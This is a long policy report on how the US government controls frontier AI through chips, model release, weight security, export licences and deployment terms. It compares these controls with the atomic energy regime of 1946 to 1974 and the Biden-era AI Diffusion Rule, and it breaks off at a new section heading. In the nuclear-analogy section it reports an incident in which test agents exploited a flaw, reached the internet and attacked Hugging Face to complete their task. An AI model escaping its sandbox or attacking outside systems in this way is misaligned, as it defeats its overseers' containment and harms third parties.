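# Government control of frontier AI through compute, model release, security, export and deployment rules

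## What a combined regime is and which controls it joins

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build such models, and governments increasingly treat them as a matter of national security, largely because a model that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's software. A government can control the chips that train and run a frontier model, the model's release, its security, its export, and how customers use it. A combined regime is one government's coordinated use of several of these controls.

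The controls overlap even when nobody plans it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. As a result, Americans also lost access for a couple of weeks because of an export rule.

### The five controls

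In this report, compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

- Compute control decides who gets the chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology, made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer start from a presumption of refusal and judge each application on its own facts.
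- Release control decides whether, when and to whom a developer may offer a new model. The Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to start with a small group of approved organisations, according to the lawyers' survey in Mondaq (2026).
- Security control sets how well a developer must protect the model, above all its weights. US agencies have mostly given advice here. An example is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which two security agencies and the federal police recommended defences against copying.
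- Export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. The June order to Anthropic was the first use of this power to restrict foreign access to frontier models, as Mondaq notes.
- Deployment control governs what customers, including the government itself, may do with a model. When Anthropic tried to keep limits on how officials used its models, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that officials consider unsafe to rely on.

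These labels are based on what officials control, not the statute they use. The January decision on the H200 counts as a compute control, even though officials made it under export law.

### One model, from the chips to users abroad

Suppose a company in California is training a frontier model, with half of its chips in Texas and half in its own data centre in Malaysia. The Texas chips need no export licence, but the Malaysian ones fall under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule. Since November 19, 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. A French competitor building a data centre in Malaysia would have to apply for a licence, which BIS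 could refuse.

Training then takes months. No federal official has to approve the run itself, but BIS regulates some of the related activity. Showing technology on the control list to an engineer inside the United States who is a foreign citizen legally counts as an export to her country (a "deemed export"), and BIS can refuse the licence. The company also needs permission to rent more than a certain volume of spare capacity in Malaysia to a Chinese firm.

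Training produces a file of weights, perhaps a few terabytes in size. Officials have the least control at this stage. They can publish security advice, or write security conditions into a contract if the company wants government work, but otherwise the company decides how to protect the weights.

Before release, the company may take the model to the government under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", organisations that get access before the public. The company can choose those partners together with officials.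 Officials could therefore object to a partner, but on paper they cannot forbid the release, because the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

The company also has to decide whether to sell access over the internet or let anyone download the weights. An open-weight release rules out most of the later decisions. Users who run a model on their own machines need not share data with its developer. Hospitals and banks like this, but it also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse, as the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out.

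If the company keeps the weights and sells access, two more government bodies can intervene. BIS can require an individual company to get an export licence by sending it an "is-informed letter", without public rulemaking. Foreign customers then lose access until BIS grants the licence. A government department that wants to buy the model can also insist on its own terms of use and refuse to deal with a company that rejects them.

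### Why each control leaks without the others

Chip controls rest on the idea that a rival without chips cannot train a frontier model, but a rival that steals a model's weights can skip the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At those prices, the cost of one training run would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. A thief still needs some chips to run the model, and more to serve many users, so chip controls limit the damage from a theft without preventing it. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irretrievably.

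Companies can get around chip controls without theft by renting computing time. From October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the text did not say whether selling computing time to such an entity counted. Chinese companies therefore could not buy the chips but apparently could rent them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth around $100 million, and that the Indonesian operator bought the hardware only after it had found its Chinese customer.

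The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or some twenty other countries. The limit equals the full output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This requirement does not cover smaller rentals or systems that only rank or recommend products and content. But the rule also removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records, although the Commerce Department had never enforced it.

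Distillation is harder to stop, because it needs neither the weights nor a break-in. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. Companies routinely and legitimately do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing it to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, through proxies and shared subscriptions that hid who was asking. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the charges unfounded and said the whole industry uses the technique. It is very hard to judge from outside how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. It does seem clear that even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it, since the copying needs only access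 to the model's answers. The defence is to decide who gets an account and monitor what they do with it, which is a matter of deployment and export rules.

One allegation involves two of these gaps. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model using distilled American models and Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot did not need to have chips shipped to China or steal model files. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, the case was one of the main reasons for the new rental rule.

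### How secure the weights are

Any combined regime relies heavily on security, so it matters what "secure" means. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribery to armed break-in. It then defined five security levels according to the attacker each should stop, with each level including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some of what it adds |
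|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled staff, industrial spies | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
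| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of attacks such states care about most | Storage on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The measures listed for SL4 and SL5 rest more on informed judgement than on measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

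RAND also expected that reaching SL5 would take help from the national security community. A company that wants protection from the best foreign intelligence services probably has to let in its own country's services, which then get to know its building, staff and model. Security may therefore bring the state closer to the company than any other control does, even though it has the least law behind it.

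Like model weights, the ideas behind better training methods are worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to them. Some of these ideas can leak in a brief conversation, which export licences and secure storage are poorly suited to preventing.

### From requests to ownership

Officials can apply any of the five controls gently or firmly. The mildest form is a request, like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. A voluntary agreement has more structure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as voluntary in form but notes the institutions it builds, with classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. Contracts allow firmer terms, and in 2026 the US government proposed some that would let it use any AI it buys as it chooses. Licensing rules can also set conditions. For example, suppliers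 of chips to American companies' data centres in Malaysia need no licence as long as they file monthly reports with BIS.

State ownership is at the far end of the range of controls. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually starts with subsidies, equity stakes, dependence on government orders and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and on that definition it has already begun. This stretches the word a good deal, since a non-voting stake of 5 per cent gives the state no say over a release. The Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours by sending a letter, without owning any shares, so a control's legal form is a poor guide to its force.

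The same caution applies to the word "voluntary". A company that knows officials can restrict its exports overnight may hesitate to decline a review, and lawyers writing in Mondaq interpret the events of June 2026 this way. If companies release models only with the government's assent, the result is de facto licensing, whatever the order says about permits.

Most of the legal authority in the American cases comes from three statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main authority for controls on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to submit reports and to fill government orders first. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions with foreign parties after declaring a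 national emergency over a threat from abroad.

None of the three was designed for frontier models, and they sometimes fit poorly. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026. The bill has not become law, but BIS went ahead with its November rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act supports every part of the rule.

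### Gaps on one side, power on the other

The case for joining the controls is that a determined rival will use whichever route is left open. It could rent chips if one office restricts chip sales while another ignores rentals, or query the models if nobody checks who is using them. Policies can conflict even within one government. In January 2026 the United States eased sales of the H200 chip to China, and in November it restricted Chinese rentals of the same class of chip. When BIS announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

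The case against joining these controls is that it gives the government more leverage over a company that refuses its demands. If separate offices hold the controls, a developer that disputes contract terms with the Pentagon can still get chips, export licences and a fair review of its next model. If one authority holds them all, a dispute over any of them can spread to the rest, and the company has no other office to turn to. Officials can use this threat to pressure a company without carrying it out. Kalash sees a similar conflict in public shareholding, arguing that a government cannot credibly be a company's owner, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. Kalash proposes that a passive fund hold the shares, with firewalls between it and the ministries that buy or regulate AI.

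Such firewalls separate the controls again, so some of the gaps may return. But a government can probably close some gaps without centralizing decisions. Agencies can share what they know about a smuggler or a suspicious customer without giving one office a veto over everything, and much of the leakage described above looks like a failure to share information or write clear rules. The main thing to look for in any actual regime is how far the government can close the gaps while keeping decisions divided among several agencies. This applies to the American atomic monopoly of 1946, China's registration of models and plans for a single national AI project.

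Five questions make it possible to compare such different arrangements. Which of the controls did the government join? Who held them, whether one official, several agencies, a commission or a court? What was their legal basis for acting, and did the legislature intend the law to be used for that purpose? What published standard did they use to decide? A developer cannot prepare for a threshold it is not allowed to see. Who could appeal, to whom, and could they do so soon enough to matter?

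## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and what followed

American atomic energy after the Second World War is the fullest case of one government holding every control over a new technology. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the War Department's first bill for peacetime would have let the military keep much of its power. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition to the bill because of the military's role and the strict secrecy, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the government's information rules. The law that President Truman signed on August 1, 1946 met the first objection by putting a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge, but it kept the wartime controls on information.

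### One commission for everything

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members were appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The AEC owned every plant that produced fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also owned all fissionable material, including any that a private researcher might make later. Laboratories and hospitals could borrow some, in amounts too small for a weapon. Mines could stay private, but moving uranium after it was mined required a licence.

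Each of the five controls over frontier AI has a rough counterpart in the Act.

| Control | Counterpart in 1946 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | State ownership of plants and fissionable material; licences for uranium and thorium | AEC; the president set the yearly output |
| Release | Secrecy for nearly all atomic information; no patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing the material | AEC |
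| Security | Background investigations, clearances, inspections | FBI investigated, AEC decided |
| Export | No export of fissionable material; no exchange of industrial information with other nations | Congress, which alone could lift the ban on exchange |
| Deployment | Licences for civilian use; bomb production only with the president's consent, renewed yearly | AEC and president, with a 90-day wait in Congress before civilian licences |

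The AEC could in principle license civilian uses, but no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so this restriction alone ruled out private nuclear power.

The Act defined "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the AEC cleared the data for publication. Such information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, without any official having to classify it and even if that person had never worked for the government. The maximum penalty for disclosure was death, if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. An early draft had tried to leave basic science free, but Congress dropped the distinction because it could not find a workable line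 between science and know-how.

The Act also cut off Britain and Canada from nuclear information, though both had helped build the bomb. It barred exchanges on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its clearance rules kept allies from seeing weapons data. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a substantial rift with Britain as a result.

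As a piece of law, the Act compares well with the American measures on AI. Congress wrote it specifically for atomic energy and said who would make the decisions. The AEC's actions were open to ordinary judicial review. An owner who disputed the price of seized property received half of the AEC's valuation at once and could sue for more. But the standard for decisions was much looser, since the AEC could refuse a licence whenever it thought granting one would be "inimical to the common defense and security".

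### What the regime prevented

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, three years after the Act. Britain, working without American help, followed on October 3, 1952. By August 1953 the Soviet Union had also tested a thermonuclear device. *Atomic Energy Acts*, a reference article, treats that test as the end of the argument for extreme secrecy.

The law is only partly to blame for this. Soviet spies had taken a great deal from the wartime project before the AEC existed, and news of their spying, which broke in early 1946, was one reason Congress made the rules so strict. Still, the American monopoly was short, and excluding Britain at most delayed an ally's bomb.

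Secrecy had worked better on a much smaller scale, when it involved a few papers and a small group of people who agreed on the danger. In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission from publication, without any government order. One of the papers indicated that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Nobody can know what they would have done with the American result, but the episode is probably the best evidence in this history that secrecy can hold back a rival.

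Wider secrecy slowed the Americans too. The Manhattan Project told people only what they needed for their own task. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that this practice had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. He thought that without this practice the bomb would most likely have been ready before the invasion of Europe. Szilard had long resented the Army's rules, so his dates deserve some caution. But the secretary of the wartime research council, who had helped run the system, also thought it had probably gone too far.

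The regime worked better against private actors. No company or private group in the United States is known to have built a bomb, in large part because making the material took enormous plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest part of making a bomb. If he was right, government ownership of the material did more than secrecy to prevent private bombs.

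### The Oppenheimer hearing

Before anyone could see Restricted Data, the FBI had to report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC had to determine that access would not endanger security. Since the government controlled the whole field, a scientist who lost a clearance could no longer work in it.

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee from 1947 to 1952. In 1949 that committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its charges cited his communist associations, many of which officials had known about for a decade, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954, found him loyal, and voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners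 agreed by four to one on June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

The AEC used Oppenheimer as a consultant, brought the charges against him and made the final decision in his case. The congressional committee overseeing the AEC was not an independent check either, since the letter that started the case came from William Borden, who had until recently been the committee's chief staff member. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

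A security rule written against spies also let officials remove an adviser whose advice they disliked, without proving that he had leaked anything. This created a risk that other scientists would keep quiet, though it is hard to say how many did.

### From ownership to licences

Congress began to loosen the regime in 1951, when it allowed some sharing of reactor and production data with other countries if the president found that this would not endanger security. The larger change came with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the act mainly to fear of falling behind Britain, which was making progress with civilian reactors, and the Soviet Union, which might do the same. One AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race".

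The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence (U.S. Congress, 1954). The AEC first issued a construction permit, then a licence to operate once it had approved the finished plant. It could also declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk" to security, a looser test than the 1946 Act's requirement that publication not adversely affect security at all. The 1954 Act also provided for hearings and judicial review. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies. That arrangement ended in principle on August 26, 1964, when President Johnson signed a law permitting private ownership.

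Custody of the bombs passed from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that from the Eisenhower administration onward the military held nearly every American weapon, although it could not use them without presidential authority. The 1946 Act had left civilian custody to the president's discretion by letting him order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so Congress barely had to change the law.

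Private ownership also meant that the government needed utilities to invest in reactors. Utilities were wary because reactors cost more than coal plants and might cause ruinous accidents. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on one plant unless the government provided more. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of cover.

### A promoter that also regulated

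The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, who were official historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the safety role, conclude that the three jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

A dispute over a reactor near Detroit shows how this worked. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex design than the other reactors then under review, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, though the agency had not ruled on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray,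 disclosed the experts' doubts. Michigan's governor asked for the report, and the AEC refused. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, betting that the safety questions would be answered during construction.

The main check on the AEC was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. All bills on atomic energy went through it, it could summon witnesses, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In the Detroit case the AEC had not done so, and then offered the experts' report only if the committee kept it confidential. The committee rejected that condition. A year later its chairman, Clinton Anderson, attached rules to the insurance bill that the AEC badly wanted. The rules made the experts' reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked them but accepted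 them to save the bill.

The committee had real power, but its members mostly wanted more reactors, and sooner. An oversight body that shares its agency's goals can punish the agency for hiding information and still do little to slow it down. In 1956 two committee members proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself. This pressure was one reason the AEC put growth ahead of unresolved safety questions.

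It also depended on what the AEC chose to reveal. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a simulated reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result proved little about plants in operation. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet and withheld information even from the Joint Committee. When the news came out, critics had good reason to distrust the agency's other assurances.

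By then, much of the effective pressure came from outside the system. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". Environmental groups, state officials and the Union of Concerned Scientists publicly challenged the AEC's safety claims. They could do so partly because so much information had become available since 1954.

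After the Detroit dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress split the agency in 1974, after the AEC had both promoted and regulated the industry for twenty years. President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, apparently hoping for faster licensing, while critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate development agency opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

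### The *Progressive* case

The Restricted Data rules outlived the AEC, and for three decades the government rarely needed a court to enforce them against outsiders. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the AEC's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges because the AEC asked them to.

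In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused to withhold Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had put together from public sources. The government argued that his use of public sources made no difference because the information was secret from birth, whoever compiled it. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. After essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, the government dropped its suit and the magazine ran the article.

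No higher court decided whether the government may impose secrecy on an idea that a private citizen worked out alone. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* counts this case as the only one in which the government took a private party to court for refusing to comply with the Restricted Data rules. The rules had worked mostly because people were willing to follow them.

### Fissile material, chips and weights

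The heads of AI companies like to compare AI to nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened himself to Szilard, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* carries in Russian, and some American officials talk of a new Manhattan Project. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts such parallels because they comfort people, who know that the arms race did not end in nuclear war. His complaint about how people use the history is fair, although the record of the AEC is not especially comforting.

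Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that both technologies leave enormous decisions to single individuals. But the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, is chosen by voters and can be impeached by Congress, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the chief executive who decides to release a model answers to investors.

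Her more damaging point concerns what the Pentagon calls "surety", or keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies lock warheads away, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. Gibbons describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a closed environment. Unlike warheads, which cannot leave storage on their own, the agents exploited a flaw to reach the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

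Gibbons wants binding rules for every developer. She writes that if models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that anyone can provide it.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than they can track the components of AI. Dnes.bg's report on the essay, *Късметът може да изчезне*, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model.

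The best reply to these critics draws on what Groves said about the material. If plutonium was the hard part of the bomb, then chips are the right comparison to plutonium, and it matters less that models are easy to copy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, few factories can make them, and a large data centre is difficult to hide. A government that controlled the chips could tolerate losing some secrets, much as the AEC could.

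Chips are only partly comparable to plutonium. They are scarce physical objects that officials can count, so some form of licensing is feasible. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. Thousands of businesses have a legitimate use for a rack of chips, whereas hardly anyone outside government had one for a bomb's worth of plutonium in 1946. Chips, unlike plutonium, can also be used remotely, and Chinese companies have done this by renting chips in Southeast Asia.

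The nuclear comparison is much weaker after training. Someone who steals the plutonium for one bomb can make one bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights can copy them any number of times and run them at low cost. The weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint, but they are as easy to copy and pass on as a blueprint. Chip controls can therefore do something like the job of the 1946 Act until training ends. After that, control depends on security, where the nuclear record is least encouraging.

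Another difference from AI is that Washington had already paid for the bomb by 1946, so Congress mostly moved plants, patents and contracts from the Army to the AEC and had little private property to take. Almost all atomic information also originated inside government projects, which helps explain why a rule as extreme as "born classified" could function for so long. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that control was more straightforward because states had developed the technology, but adds that accidents happened anyway. Private investors have paid for most of frontier AI, and Congress would have to compensate them if it copied the 1946 Act. A secrecy rule would also apply to thousands of engineers and academics who never agreed to work for the state. Many of them would be in the same position as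 *The Progressive*, and many others would be abroad, beyond the reach of American courts.

The years from 1954 to 1974 are therefore a closer match than 1946, because private companies then owned the plants and the government licensed them while hoping they would succeed. The match is still loose, since the AEC had to persuade reluctant utilities to build reactors, whereas AI companies already want to train larger models. But the commissioners who approved the Detroit reactor were careful people who believed that the country was in a race. That belief made them readier to assume that the safety questions would be answered in time. An official who licenses AI models while worrying about China would be under much the same pressure.

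## The Biden administration's design: compute reporting and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the most complete American plan so far for combining controls on frontier AI. The plan consisted of an executive order in October 2023, followed by an export rule and a second executive order in January 2025, days before the administration left office. Like the atomic energy law of 1954, it left the expensive equipment privately owned and relied on licences and reports. The government never enforced the most ambitious parts of the plan and no longer enforces any of it.

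### Reports on training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its compulsory part used the Defense Production Act. Companies training or planning to train a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they guarded it against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large chip clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

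"Large enough" meant more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. One Nvidia H100 chip, at roughly 10^15 operations per second, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. No publicly known model had reached this level in October 2023. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size could realistically complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

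The order gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or a release. Even so, critics objected that Congress had written the 1950 law to secure military supplies, and that requiring continuing reports on commercial software in peacetime stretched the law. The administration replied that the defence industry would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know about them. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

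### Three groups of countries

The order mostly concerned training in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered exports of chips and model weights. Earlier rules had kept even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other adversaries. This one also restricted exports of large numbers of chips to almost every other country.

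BIS gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in third countries to buy chips they could not get at home, and developers were planning clusters many times larger than any that existed, some of which would probably be built abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) points out that companies tend to build data centres where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and those places are not always reliable American partners.

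The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions based on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence if the buyer certifies how it will use them | No licence if the recipient meets security conditions |
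| Middle group | About 120 countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a licence; licences up to a national cap; more for approved operators | Refusal presumed, with an exception for companies based in the United States or a close ally |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

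The count of about 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

The certificate required of allied buyers also covered rentals. A German company, for example, had to promise not to rent anyone from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a controlled model. For American cloud companies, the rule added a warning sign to BIS's compliance guidance about helping certain foreign customers train such models. ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces it. These provisions would have narrowed the rental gap almost two years before the November 2026 rule, but only for very large training runs.

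### How many chips a country could have

BIS counted computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP), so that a seller could not get around a cap by shipping fewer but faster chips. The formula for one chip is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because each step is two operations, then multiplies it by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. The main server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.7 trillion steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The strictest tier of control started at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

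Dividing the limits in the Federal Register by 15,830 gives the number of H100s each one allowed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| National cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| National cap after security assurances to Washington | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
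| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

A country could import more chips than its national cap, because the cap counted only chips shipped under individual licences and excluded small orders and the chips of approved operators. Thirty separate companies that each bought the small-order maximum would have brought in about 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the national cap for all three years. Each buyer had to certify its total, and the seller had to pass the certificate to BIS, but a smuggler who could set up one front company could probably have set up enough of them to get around the per-company limit.

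If the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, which is fairly typical of large training runs, a buyer with 1,700 H100s would need 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the small-order limit kept one honest buyer far from the frontier. A country that put its whole cap into one cluster would need about 59 days. BIS wanted the cap to allow "any AI models short of the frontier", so it must have expected the frontier to move well beyond 10^26 by 2027.

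### Approved operators

Companies that wanted more chips than this could apply to become "validated end users", accepting security conditions in exchange for a standing permission. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024, and the new rule divided it into two types.

The universal version was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the adversary group, subject to quotas. They could keep at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and at most 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 250,000 of them in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in a single country such as the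 United Arab Emirates. To use its full quota, it would have had to build in at least four of these countries.

The national version was open to companies based anywhere outside the adversary group. It gave them the quarterly allowances in the table for each country where they operated. BIS set the allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

Both versions required an intensive application, which several departments reviewed. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. Applicants had to disclose any dealings with military or government bodies in China and the other adversary countries. Holders of the universal version also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. The rule thus used access to chips to get security commitments that BIS had no direct power to impose on a data centre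 in, for example, Brazil.

### The first export control on model weights

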